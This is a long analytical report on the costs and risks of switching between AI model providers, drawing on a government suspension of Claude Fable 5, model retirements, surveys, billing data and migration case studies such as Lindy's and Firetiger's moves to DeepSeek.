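A government order can also cut off customers it was not aimed at. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026; Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government feared that attackers could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic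 replied that the technique it had seen found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

GitHub Copilot, which offered Fable 5 to its own users, suspended it the same day, according to OutlierKit (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working. One developer moved automated work from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 and reported in *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that none of it stalled. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, so foreign customers waited longer. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

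Customers probably lost little because Fable 5 was only three days old and few had rebuilt their programs around it. The same order a year after a model's release would have affected software that depended on the model. Bove reports that Anthropic has since agreed to let federal authorities test its strongest models before release, which should make a sudden order after release less likely.

### Retirement on a schedule

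Model retirement affects every customer of a proprietary model, while most will never face a government order. The provider first deprecates a model by announcing an end date and recommending a replacement. On the end date it retires the model, and requests to it fail. Customers can plan for this, although Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice is tight for a firm that needs six weeks to switch.

Providers also retire interfaces. OpenAI introduced its Assistants API in 2023 to let developers store conversations on its servers and search files kept there. In August 2025 it announced it would shut the interface down on August 26, 2026, and directed customers to the newer Responses API. Even customers that stayed with OpenAI and kept the same model had to rewrite the code that started conversations, ran tools and read replies.

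Moving stored conversations took extra work because OpenAI offered no automatic tool for it. OpenAI advised customers to start new conversations in the new system and copy old ones over as needed. Companies that kept their own record of conversations and used the older Chat Completions API did not have to change anything. Assistants API customers had a year's notice, which is ample time for nearly any firm to make the change.

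Retiring old models also lets a provider change its terms for customers who would prefer the old ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began to require that customer data for that model be kept for 30 days, so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that this carried "real costs for us with customers". A hospital that had promised patients not to leave their data with outsiders could stay on an older Claude model, but only until Anthropic retired it. If every newer model had the same rule, the hospital would have to accept it or leave.

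### What a second provider is worth

The usual reply is that a customer who already has a second provider loses little when the first becomes unavailable, and the events mostly support this.

| Event | Notice | Replacement available beforehand | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on China, 2024 | 15 days | Chinese models, and OpenAI's own through Microsoft for some | No immediate effect for developers with overseas servers |
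| Windsurf, 2025 | Under a week | Gemini and some Claude capacity from other hosts | About six weeks of reduced access to Claude |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | None | Depended on the firm | No public figures |
| The Pentagon, 2026 | Six months | No other model publicly known on classified networks | Seven months of moving, with some work done by hand |
| Export controls, 2026 | None | Anthropic's older models | 19 days without its strongest models |
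| Assistants API, 2026 | One year | OpenAI's Responses API | No gap for customers that moved in time |

The Pentagon had the longest notice of any customer that was forced out, but its move was still one of the hardest because it had no approved alternative. The developer who lost access to Fable 5 without notice was working again almost immediately.

Keeping a replacement ready costs money. Suppose the shop loses $2,000 for each day its program is down, and a move takes 42 days and $48,000 of engineering. If its provider cut it off without notice, it would lose $84,000 of business and spend $48,000 on the move, for a total of $132,000. With a tested second provider, it might be down for one day and lose $2,000, saving $130,000. Having an engineer spend two days a month keeping the second provider's prompts and tests up to date costs $19,200 a year. Once the shop has built the fallback, maintaining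 it pays for itself only if the chance of a sudden cutoff is above about 15% a year. For a firm that would lose $20,000 a day, the threshold is about 2%.

For an ordinary shop, 15% is probably far too high. Providers and governments have mostly cut off rivals, firms with ties to China, and parties to a political fight. An American retailer outside these groups would have lost only Fable 5, for 19 days. But these are the cases that made the news, and the news is unlikely to cover a small firm whose account a provider closes by mistake. Retirement notices go to all customers but leave them time to prepare.

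A second provider may also fail to help when a customer needs it. Other hosts could not supply enough Claude for Windsurf alone in under a week. If a leading provider stopped service, thousands of customers would turn to the same few rivals on the same day, and some would find no capacity. The rivals may also be subject to the same government. During the Fable 5 shutdown, Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. A European firm that used Claude with GPT as its fallback would have depended on the US government for access to both.

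That firm would be safer with an open-weight model on its own machines or on a European host, because neither the developer nor a foreign government could switch it off. The model might be weaker than the one it replaced, and the firm would need to test it in advance, as with any fallback.

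## How much software depends on a single provider

A second provider protects a customer only if it is ready to take over from the first. Customers in this position are hard to count, because the number of providers a firm pays doesn't show whether each of its programs has a backup. A shop might answer customers' questions with Claude and write its product descriptions with GPT, but losing Anthropic would still stop its customer service. Another shop might pay only Anthropic but keep a tested open-weight model on its own machines.

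For studying switching, the program is the better unit to count. A program depends on a single provider if it would stop working, or work much worse, without that provider's models, and nobody has prepared a replacement. The usual measures don't capture this directly. They are based on the libraries that programs load, the tokens firms send, what executives say, which providers firms pay, and the customer figures that providers publish.

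### Libraries in public code

Most programs that call a model use a code library, and each program lists the libraries it needs. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, reads these lists and reports how many public projects use a given library. The number of projects that list OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's library seems to measure dependence directly, and projects that list LiteLLM, a library that works with many providers, seem free to switch.

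But a program that loads OpenAI's library may not call OpenAI's models. The earlier Python example used that library to call Gemini, and programs that call DeepSeek or an open-weight model on the firm's own machines often use it too. Programmers usually keep the server address in a private settings file with the API key, so the public code doesn't show which provider the program calls. Anthropic's library is a somewhat better sign that a program calls Anthropic's models, although some Chinese providers accept its format too.

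A project that lists two providers' libraries is also hard to interpret. The program may be able to use either provider, or it may need both, for example because it searches documents with an OpenAI embedding model and writes answers with Claude. If each provider is available 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, a program that can switch instantly between them is down for about 13 minutes a year. A program that needs both is down for about 3.6 days, twice as long as one that uses a single provider.

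A project that lists LiteLLM can send its requests anywhere, but its prompts may suit only one model.

Download counts are even less reliable. They include every time a machine fetches a library, and many of those machines are test servers that reinstall everything whenever a programmer changes the code. A team that makes fifty changes a day and tests each on ten machines can produce 500 downloads a day, as many as 500 small firms that each install the library once. LiteLLM, a neutral library, also installs OpenAI's library, so downloading it can add to OpenAI's count.

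Counting the features a program uses would reveal more about its dependence on a provider than counting its libraries. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, gives an example from databases. Any database can run standard SQL, but Oracle also offered PL/SQL, which ran only on its own databases. Customers who wrote their business rules in PL/SQL had to rewrite decades of code to leave. Stored conversations and built-in tools tie a program to its provider in the same way. A study of public projects could sort programs by such features, but it would miss nearly all the software that businesses write for themselves and include many tutorials and abandoned experiments.

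### What firms did on Azure

Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud to count how many models each customer used per month between July 2023 and June 2025. The share of firms that used more than one rose from about 25% to about 50%.

In June 2025, most firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them, though a substantial share sent at least 15% to a second. If slightly more than half of all firms used only one model, and most of the rest relied almost entirely on one, then more than three quarters of Azure's customers did one or the other. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were trying out other models rather than using different ones for different jobs.

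Token counts can hide a firm's dependence on a second model. If the shop sent 95% of its tokens to a cheap model for order questions and 5% to a stronger one for refund disputes, it would need both, but its token counts would look like those of a firm only testing the stronger one.

The figures also count models, not providers. Azure's customers used mainly OpenAI's models, so many of the firms with several models probably depended entirely on OpenAI. A firm that upgraded in the middle of a month would briefly appear to use two models. The figures can also miss a second provider, because Azure did not sell Claude until after the data end. A firm that bought GPT from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon would appear to use only GPT.

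The Azure data therefore can't show how many firms split their work between providers, but they show that firms concentrated their use on one model even when trying another was easy. Using a second model on Azure requires no new account or contract, and two OpenAI models accept nearly the same requests. The remaining explanations are that firms avoided the work of testing and adjusting prompts, or that one model was good enough for everything they did.

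### Three or more model families

Surveys of large companies seem to show that most don't depend on a single provider. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that 81% of the companies they surveyed use three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. All three work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI.

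The survey covered 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An outside company picked them from its own database, not at random, and chose only people whose companies were already deploying AI. Even for a random sample of 100, the margin of error on the 81% would be about eight percentage points.

The 81% covers models "in testing or production", so a company where one team tried Gemini for a week could count it as a model family it used. In the same survey, 44% of companies used Claude in production and just over 63% used it in testing or production, so about three in ten of the companies using Claude were only testing it. Messer's article has a chart with the same two percentages, 68% and 81%, but describes the companies as "running" three or more families, which obscures that some may only have been testing them.

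In production, 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's. These shares add up to 122%, so as a rough check, at least 22% of the companies must have used both, and at most 44% could have. Wang, Kahl and Xu also cite a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies from the data company Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic. At least about 40% of that panel therefore used both, but Yipit counts applications such as chatbots as well as API use.

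A company may use several providers for different tasks. In the survey, OpenAI led in general chatbots, searching company knowledge and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. A company that follows this pattern may have support software that works only with GPT and coding agents that work only with Claude. In that case, it can bargain with both providers, and its programmers already know both formats, but its support software would stop if OpenAI cut it off.

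Wang, Kahl and Xu add that many OpenAI customers still use older models because these "work well enough", and they conclude that switching costs are rising. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a company content with an old model for a routine job has little to gain from a new one, whoever makes it.

### If the vendor disappeared tomorrow

Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, asked executives directly how much they depend on one company. It surveyed 542 American executives and decision-makers between January 30 and February 6, 2026, all at organizations that pay for at least one AI product. Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*, gives their answers to what would happen if their primary AI vendor's services ended tomorrow:

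| Expected effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 6% |
| Lower efficiency, but core functions intact | 20% |
| At least one key business function stops working correctly | 47% |
| Most or all operations affected | 27% |

Respondents were thinking about losing their provider overnight, so the 6% is not the share of firms that could change provider without disruption. Similarly, few firms could lose their email provider tomorrow without interruption, but many could move to another one over a month.

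In a separate question about planned moves, 89% of respondents to Zapier's survey said they could switch vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Two thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those, or about 38% of all respondents, said the attempt had failed or taken much more effort than expected. Since 89% and 38% add up to 127%, at least 27% of respondents had been through a failed or unexpectedly hard move and still thought they could switch within four weeks. They may have learned from the first attempt, or, as executives, they may not have done the work themselves.

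The survey also doesn't measure dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic in particular, because an "AI vendor" could be a model provider or a company that sells a transcription tool or a sales assistant. Zapier sells a way to swap models without rebuilding workflows, so it has a reason to emphasize the difficulty of switching. Still, 44% of respondents said they used several AI vendors to spread risk, and 42% had contingency plans. These figures are a better indication than the 81% in the other survey of how many firms have prepared a replacement, though a contingency plan may be only a document.

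An IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives found that 71% considered it difficult to switch their main AI vendor and 81% expected a seven-day outage to cause severe or critical disruption, according to Rallies. IBM sells software for managing AI systems, so it too benefits if executives worry about dependence. The 71% is consistent with Zapier's 89%, because a move can take less than a month and still be difficult.

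### Bills and customer figures

Payment records don't rely on executives' memories or guesses. Ramp, which issues company cards and pays invoices for businesses, can see which AI companies its customers pay. According to Axios, Ramp's data show that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026.

A bill doesn't show what the money bought. A payment to OpenAI might cover API requests from a program that runs the business, or chatbot subscriptions for twelve employees. Firms that buy through a cloud company are even harder to identify, because their bill comes from Amazon or Google. This is a large gap, since McEachran reports from Anthropic's prospectus that 48% of the company's revenue between January and September 2026 came through cloud providers.

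The prospectus gives the most detailed customer figures that any leading provider has published. As of September 30, 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, including more than 1,900 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. Anthropic repeated these counts in its amended filing on November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). According to Sacra, a company that researches private firms, the 11,900 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from roughly 40 million smaller customers.

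These bands show who could recover the cost of switching. In the earlier example, a rival was 30% cheaper and the move cost $48,000. A customer that spends $100,000 a year would save $2,500 a month and need about 19 months to recover the cost, while one that spends $1 million would need about two months. The comparison is least realistic for the largest customers, because they usually have many programs to move. Even so, they would need a great many before the cost outweighed the saving.

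Spending is also concentrated among a few buyers. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together made up about 25%, according to McEachran. Sacra reports that 79% of third-quarter revenue came from customers outside the top five, which puts the top five's share at about 21%. If the top five were the same companies in both periods, their share was about 29% in the first half of the year.

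The biggest customers may have stayed despite that decline, because Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that a customer's share could fall below 10% even if its spending increased sixfold. More importantly, the figures measure how much Anthropic depends on its customers. A company that supplies 5% of Anthropic's revenue might send every request to Claude or spend twice as much with OpenAI.

Anthropic's net revenue retention, about 900%, has the same weakness. This measure usually divides what last year's customers pay now by what they paid then. Suppose 100 customers each paid $1,000 a month, and a year later 40 have left and the other 60 pay $15,000 each. Net revenue retention is 60 × $15,000 ÷ $100,000 = 900%, despite the lost customers. The figure shows that customers who stayed are spending far more on Claude, but not how many left or whether those who stayed also increased their spending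 on other providers.

Sacra reports that Anthropic's contracted but unearned revenue had risen to $13.8 billion by September. That is only about two and a half months of sales at the third quarter's rate, so contracts still explain little of why customers stay. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by use, but this includes spending by employees who use Claude Code as well as spending by the customers' own software. A programmer can change coding tools without rewriting the company's products.

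### Dependence through someone else's software

A firm can also depend on a provider it has never paid directly. If a shop bought its customer-service program from a software company that runs it on Claude, the shop would have no Anthropic account or API key and might not know which model answers its customers. Anthropic would not appear on the shop's bills or in a survey of the providers it uses.

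This indirect dependence is probably growing. Wang, Kahl and Xu found that large companies were moving toward ready-made applications for most uses, even in areas where they had usually built their own. The average company in their survey spent about $7 million a year on language models and nearly $6 million on AI applications. In IBM's survey, 91% of executives said they couldn't see well enough how their AI vendors, models and infrastructure depended on one another.

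The software company bears the switching cost and can spread it across its clients. For example, a $48,000 move comes to $120 per client for a company with 400 clients. When Verint moved most of its question answering from Claude to Qwen3-32B, its clients changed models too, without rewriting any code. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Spellbook's clients did not have to change accounts when it made this move.

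Clients give up some control under this arrangement, because the software company decides when to move and which model to use. If the software company loses access to its provider, all 400 clients lose the service on the same day. A client that buys support software from one company and accounting software from another may also think it has spread its risk, even though both products run on Claude.

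Many applications offer a choice of models, which reduces the risk. Some investors guess that the two customers that each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot (量子位, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*), though neither the filing nor the companies have confirmed this. Both coding tools offered OpenAI's and Google's models alongside Claude, so if the guess is right, Anthropic's two largest customers were among those best prepared to move their users elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that users of the same coding application choose different models at any given time.

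How much firms using Salesforce's products indirectly depend on a model provider is determined by which models those products call and whether Salesforce can replace them. Rework, a business-software company, argues that these firms have indirect exposure to Anthropic because Salesforce owns about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, but owning shares in a provider doesn't make a company's software depend on it.

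### Reconciling the measures

The measures disagree mostly because they count different things.

| Measure | Finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Azure records, to June 2025 | About half of firms used several models, and most of those sent over 90% of tokens to one | Models bought outside Azure |
| Andreessen Horowitz survey, published January 2026 | 81% of large companies used or tested three or more model families | Whether any single program can use more than one |
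| Zapier survey, early 2026 | 44% used several AI vendors to spread risk, and 6% could lose the main one without interruption | Which vendors were model providers |
| Ramp payment data, April 2026 | Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers | Purchases through cloud companies, and what the money bought |
| Anthropic's prospectus, September 2026 | The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of nine-month revenue | What the same customers spend with rivals |

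The findings fit together if most large companies buy from several providers but tune each program for one. Such a company would look diversified in a survey even though each program sends almost all its tokens to a single model. The Azure figures suggest that smaller firms more often have only one provider, but gaps in the Azure data make that uncertain. The evidence is weakest on tested replacements. The share of firms that could keep an important program running without its provider is probably well below the 81% that use several model families, and Zapier's figure of 42% with contingency plans may be closer to an upper limit than an average.

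Outages would provide better evidence. When Claude stops working for an hour, OpenRouter and the cloud companies can see which customers start sending the same kind of request to another provider. If 1,000 programs normally use only Claude and 120 switch to GPT during the outage, about 12% have a working fallback. A single company would miss fallbacks that don't run through its service, so its estimate would be too low unless several companies combined their records. They would also need to check whether the replacement's answers were good enough, since a program that keeps running with bad answers still depends on the original model.

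Regulators already collect some information on indirect dependence. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology suppliers, including subcontractors behind critical services, and to record how hard each supplier would be to replace. If regulators published totals by model provider, outsiders could see how many critical banking services rely on the same one. Banks make these replaceability judgments themselves, so a regulator could check a random sample of them by asking each bank to turn off the provider in a test system for an hour and record what still worked.

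## How much work a change of provider takes, and whether coding agents reduce it

A bank can find out whether it has a replacement ready by turning off its provider for an hour. If it has none, it also needs to know how long building one would take. Executives tend to be optimistic about this. In Zapier's survey, 89% thought they could change vendors within four weeks, but people whose companies have recently replaced a model report more work than that estimate suggests.

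### VentureBeat's survey of model swaps

In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether, during the previous year, their company had put a different model into an application already in use without replacing the application itself. Marshall reports that 47% said yes. Those respondents then estimated the engineering work beyond changing the model itself:

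| Engineering work | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Almost none, close to a configuration change | 13% |
| More than that, but less than a few weeks | 17% |
| A few weeks to a month | 34% |
| More than a month | 36% |

Marshall gives the top and bottom figures and a total of 70% for a few weeks or more. The middle rows are calculated by subtraction, and the 17% may include people who gave no estimate. At most 64% of the swaps therefore took a month or less. The comparison with Zapier's 89% is rough because Zapier asked about all kinds of AI vendors.

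The new model did as well as the old one or better for 55% of these respondents. The other 45% said either that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model. Since 70% needed weeks of work, at least 25% spent weeks on a swap that went well, so much of the work must go into something other than repairing failures.

The sample was probably small. VentureBeat's five surveys in June 2026 had between 101 and 157 respondents each, and it warned in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* that the samples were self-selected and that readers should treat some findings as directional. In the August wave of its survey on agent platforms, 162 companies named a main platform (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). If the October wave was about that size, about 76 respondents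 had swapped a model, and the margin of error on the 70% would be about ten points even in a random sample.

Respondents may also have meant different things by "a few weeks", some counting the time that passed and others the hours that engineers worked. Companies that expected a hard swap and never tried it aren't in the 70%. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said he would let a small model finish a coding challenge that a larger one had started, but in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

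The most important limit is that VentureBeat's question covers any new model, so a company that upgraded from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 and a company that left Claude for Gemini would both answer yes. VentureBeat also did not ask why companies swapped models, which parts they reworked, or whether they used a gateway.

### Separating a change of provider from an upgrade

Customers who stay with a provider also have to migrate when their model is retired, so the switching cost is only the extra work of changing provider. If a customer needed seven weeks to move to a rival's model and five to move to its own provider's next one, VentureBeat's survey would record either move as taking more than a month, although the switching cost would be two weeks. The survey therefore shows that changing models takes a lot of work, but the switching cost could still be low.

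Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) distinguishes upgrades within a provider from changes of provider. In mid-2025, the investment firm, which has put money into Anthropic and OpenRouter, surveyed 150 people who make technical decisions at large companies and funded startups. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had changed provider. So about one in seven of those who changed models also changed provider.

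Menlo concluded that switching vendors was "relatively easy, but increasingly rare". The survey supports only the second claim, because it counted changes without measuring the work they took. A small number of changes could reflect high switching costs or satisfied customers. The 11% also represents only about 16 people.

If the swaps in VentureBeat's survey had the same mix, 14 of every 100 were changes of provider and 86 were upgrades. Even if all 14 changes of provider took weeks, 56 of the upgrades (65%) did too. The mix may well have shifted since 2025, as cheap Chinese models drew customers away from American ones. If half of the swaps were changes of provider, at least 20 of the 50 upgrades still took weeks. Under either assumption, many upgrades take weeks, but the survey doesn't show how much more work a change of provider takes.

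Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55%, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Menlo also estimates that total business spending on deployed AI grew 5.4-fold in the same period. If API spending grew at that rate, Google's API sales to businesses more than doubled, from 21% of the 2025 total to the equivalent of 49% of it (9% × 5.4). Google could therefore have lost that much share without losing any customers.

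Verint considered both a newer Claude model and rivals' models when it looked for a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, so its search gives a better idea of how much work upgrading a model and switching providers have in common. Once the questions, hand-marked answers and grader were in place, testing a rival's model meant adding one more candidate.

Some work arises only when a company changes provider. A company that runs its agents on OpenAI's platform keeps that platform when it upgrades to a newer GPT model, but it may have to replace or adapt it to use Claude. In August, 52 of 75 companies that had OpenAI's tools for building agents told VentureBeat that these were their main platform for running agents, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's equivalent. By this measure, leaving OpenAI may involve more extra work than leaving Anthropic.

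### Two companies that left Claude

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that manages email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said Anthropic was the company's largest expense, "more than payroll", according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In June 2026, Crivello announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek's V4 model.

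The engineer Bruno Škvorc writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that Lindy moved most of the traffic for which it chooses the model, from Claude Sonnet and Gemini to DeepSeek V4 Flash. The cost of running models on that traffic fell by about 90%. Claude still runs when a user picks it or when a task needs a stronger model.

The move had five steps:

1. Lindy replayed real tasks on several candidates, including GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and tried the same model on different hosts.
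2. It tuned its prompts for DeepSeek until the scores roughly matched those of the old setup.
3. It gave the new model to a small percentage of users, including its own staff, who complain quickly and in detail.
4. It scored replies to live requests and watched whether users stayed, which takes at least a few weeks.
5. It raised the share of traffic in stages until DeepSeek handled all of it.

Škvorc writes that "changing a model name was easy," but Lindy needed the live trial because offline tests had missed problems with an earlier candidate. Kimi K2.5 did well on the replayed tasks and then failed almost at once with real users, one of whom said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight.

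For a company with such a large bill, the cost of the move is probably minor. Crivello told CNBC that the move saves millions, and even a saving of $1 million a year would repay the $48,000 of the earlier example in under three weeks. He also said that Lindy would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. That suggests he expects switching back to be cheap, as it should be while Lindy still has its old prompts and a working set of tests. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Fable by a fifth in November, which was far too little to undo a 90% saving.

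Firetiger, whose agents investigate failures in its customers' software, published test results in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek without breaking everything*. Its first three types of agent cost about $606,000 a year on Claude and $231,000 on DeepSeek, a saving of 62%. At $31,250 a month, the saving would repay a $48,000 move in just under seven weeks.

Firetiger began by changing only the address and the model name, then running its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 65% without extended reasoning and 80% with it. Firetiger called DeepSeek's scores respectable for a drop-in replacement but "nowhere near shippable". Its agents take dozens of steps on each investigation, so small differences in behavior add up. Firetiger thinks changing only the address and model name might be enough for a simple chat product.

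Both accounts come from companies with large bills whose moves succeeded. A company that gave up after two months has less reason to write about it. Both companies also moved to a much cheaper model, so the savings would have covered even a badly managed migration. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro (Fortune, 2026). A firm choosing between Claude and GPT, whose prices are close, has much less to gain from the same work.

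Some reported savings don't involve a change to software. Fortune also reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use Kimi and GLM. Employees who type questions into a different model don't have a production system to retest.

### The same model on another host

Lindy found that one model's scores varied depending on which company hosted it. Škvorc suspects that some hosts ran compressed versions or had software faults. A customer who moves to DeepSeek therefore has to test the specific host it will use, and test again if it changes hosts.

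Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared hosts of open-weight models using requests made in the last three months of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese routing service that listed 29 hosts. Most prices were within 5% of what the model's developer charged, but speed varied much more. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, while others did so for nearly 5% while handling less traffic.

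Some differences between hosts can stop a program from working. Hosts offered the same model with different limits on request length, so a program that sends long documents may work with one host and fail with another. Of the 18 hosts tested, an average of 12.2 served each model in OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 in Anthropic's. A program written for Anthropic's format can therefore be moved to fewer hosts unless its developers use a gateway or rewrite its calls.

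Hosts also reported errors in different ways. Code 200 normally means a request succeeded, but after a failure some hosts sent it with an empty reply, or with an error message in place of the answer. If the shop's program received an empty reply with code 200, it would show the customer a blank reply instead of trying again. Other hosts reported their own faults with code 400, which normally means the request itself was wrong, so a program might give up on a request that would have worked a minute later.

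Changing hosts can save money, but not always enough to pay for the tests. Li and colleagues calculated that choosing among hosts for about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B would have cost 4,577 yuan, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan at the developer's price. The difference is about $400, or the cost of half a day of an engineer's time. They matched hosts only by the name of the model and did not check whether the answers were equally good. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, and that company benefits if customers believe that choosing among hosts is worthwhile.

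### Months or years to remove Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarized the report as warning that, once the models are established, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. If that were true of a single company, it would contradict nearly everything that Lindy, Firetiger and VentureBeat's respondents described.

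The chairs' own wording is milder. In the report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they write that removing foreign technology takes years once it is "deeply embedded" in networks and public services. Their main example is telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to replace. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work", which is consistent with VentureBeat's finding that swaps took more than a month for 36% of respondents.

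The chairs' stronger point is that companies may not know which models they are using. A vendor can download a model, train it further, rename it and sell it inside a product, and the buyers may never learn where the model came from. Buyers can't replace a model they don't know they have, so the chairs recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product.

Further training also makes some replacements slower. Cursor has said it built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi. To remove Kimi, Cursor would have to choose another base model, repeat the training and test the result. Removal across the whole economy could plausibly take years, because it would involve thousands of separate searches and some retraining. That is weak evidence of how long one company needs to move a program when it already knows which model the program uses.

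### How a coding agent changes the calls

Sobrado (2026) argues in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* that AI now does the tedious work of migrating between software vendors, so customers can negotiate harder. A coding agent, in which a model reads and edits files and runs commands, is well suited to the mechanical part of changing provider.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move the shop's program from OpenAI's format to Anthropic's. The agent searches the code for OpenAI's library, model names, server addresses and the settings that hold the API key. It follows each match to the functions that depend on it and notes which features they use, such as tools or streaming. Then it rewrites the calls and the code that reads the replies to fit Anthropic's format. It runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. An engineer reviews the result.

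An agent can miss a model name that the program loads from a database, or a call inside another team's service. Passing tests can also mislead it. Programmers often replace the model with a recorded reply during testing, which makes the tests fast and free. Such tests check that the program can read a reply, so they would pass even if the new model gave only wrong answers.

Coding agents have completed much larger jobs. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its engineer Jarred Sumner had used Claude to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The agents wrote a million lines of code in under two weeks, and the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before Sumner merged it. Nineteen faults surfaced afterwards, and the team fixed them. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at API prices. Anthropic estimates that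 a migration of that size used to cost $3 million to $4 million in engineering over four years. Anthropic sells the agent and chose which migrations to describe.

The Bun project cost about 17 cents per line. Changing the API calls in an ordinary business program might touch 2,000 lines, which would cost around $330 at that rate. A small job also has fixed costs, such as an engineer's time to explain it and review the changes, but the total would still be far below a week's wages.

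*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model produced 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand. People still reviewed everything, and the models were much weaker than today's.

In a translation of code, unlike a change of model, the old code defines the correct behavior, so an agent can run both versions and treat every difference as a mistake. Mike Krieger, who leads a product team at Anthropic, used this method to move a program from Python to TypeScript. He ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions, compared the output, and had agents fix the differences until all seven passed.

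Two language models seldom write the same sentence, so someone has to decide whether a difference between their replies is harmless, an improvement or a serious error. Anthropic advises readers to build a reliable test before they begin, and to check that the original code passes it and that deliberately broken code fails. For a change of model, the test is the evaluation set, which developers have to build because the old code cannot supply it.

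### Automatic prompt tuning

Software can also do much of the work of adapting prompts to a new model. Lindy used a method called GEPA, which runs the current prompt on a batch of test cases and scores the replies. A language model then diagnoses the failures and writes a revised prompt, which GEPA keeps if it does better on some of the cases. Because GEPA keeps several prompts that succeed on different cases, it can later combine their strengths.

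Firetiger built a similar loop, which also rewrote tool descriptions. When Firetiger's agents plan how to monitor a change to a customer's software, they must consider parts of the system that the changed code doesn't mention. Claude tended to do this unprompted but DeepSeek did not, so the loop added an instruction to list what the change produces, then name everything that depends on it but does not appear in the changed code.

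The computing needed to tune a prompt costs little. If the shop tests its prompt on 200 cases in each of 50 rounds, the model writes 10,000 replies. At 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per reply, that makes 30 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens, which cost $60 + $50 = $110 at the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model that writes the revisions adds a little more. Amazon's engineers spent about 60 person-days adapting prompts to each model by hand.

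However, the software can only improve the score it is given. If the 200 cases leave out angry customers, the tuned prompt may handle them badly, and the score will not show it. The prompt can also fit quirks of the test cases, so the shop has to set some cases aside and check the final version on those. At Verint, software-tuned prompts reduced errors on the company's own questions but did no better on a public test set. A firm therefore needs a good evaluation set before the software is of any use, but can then hand it most of the tuning.

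### The $48,000 move with agents

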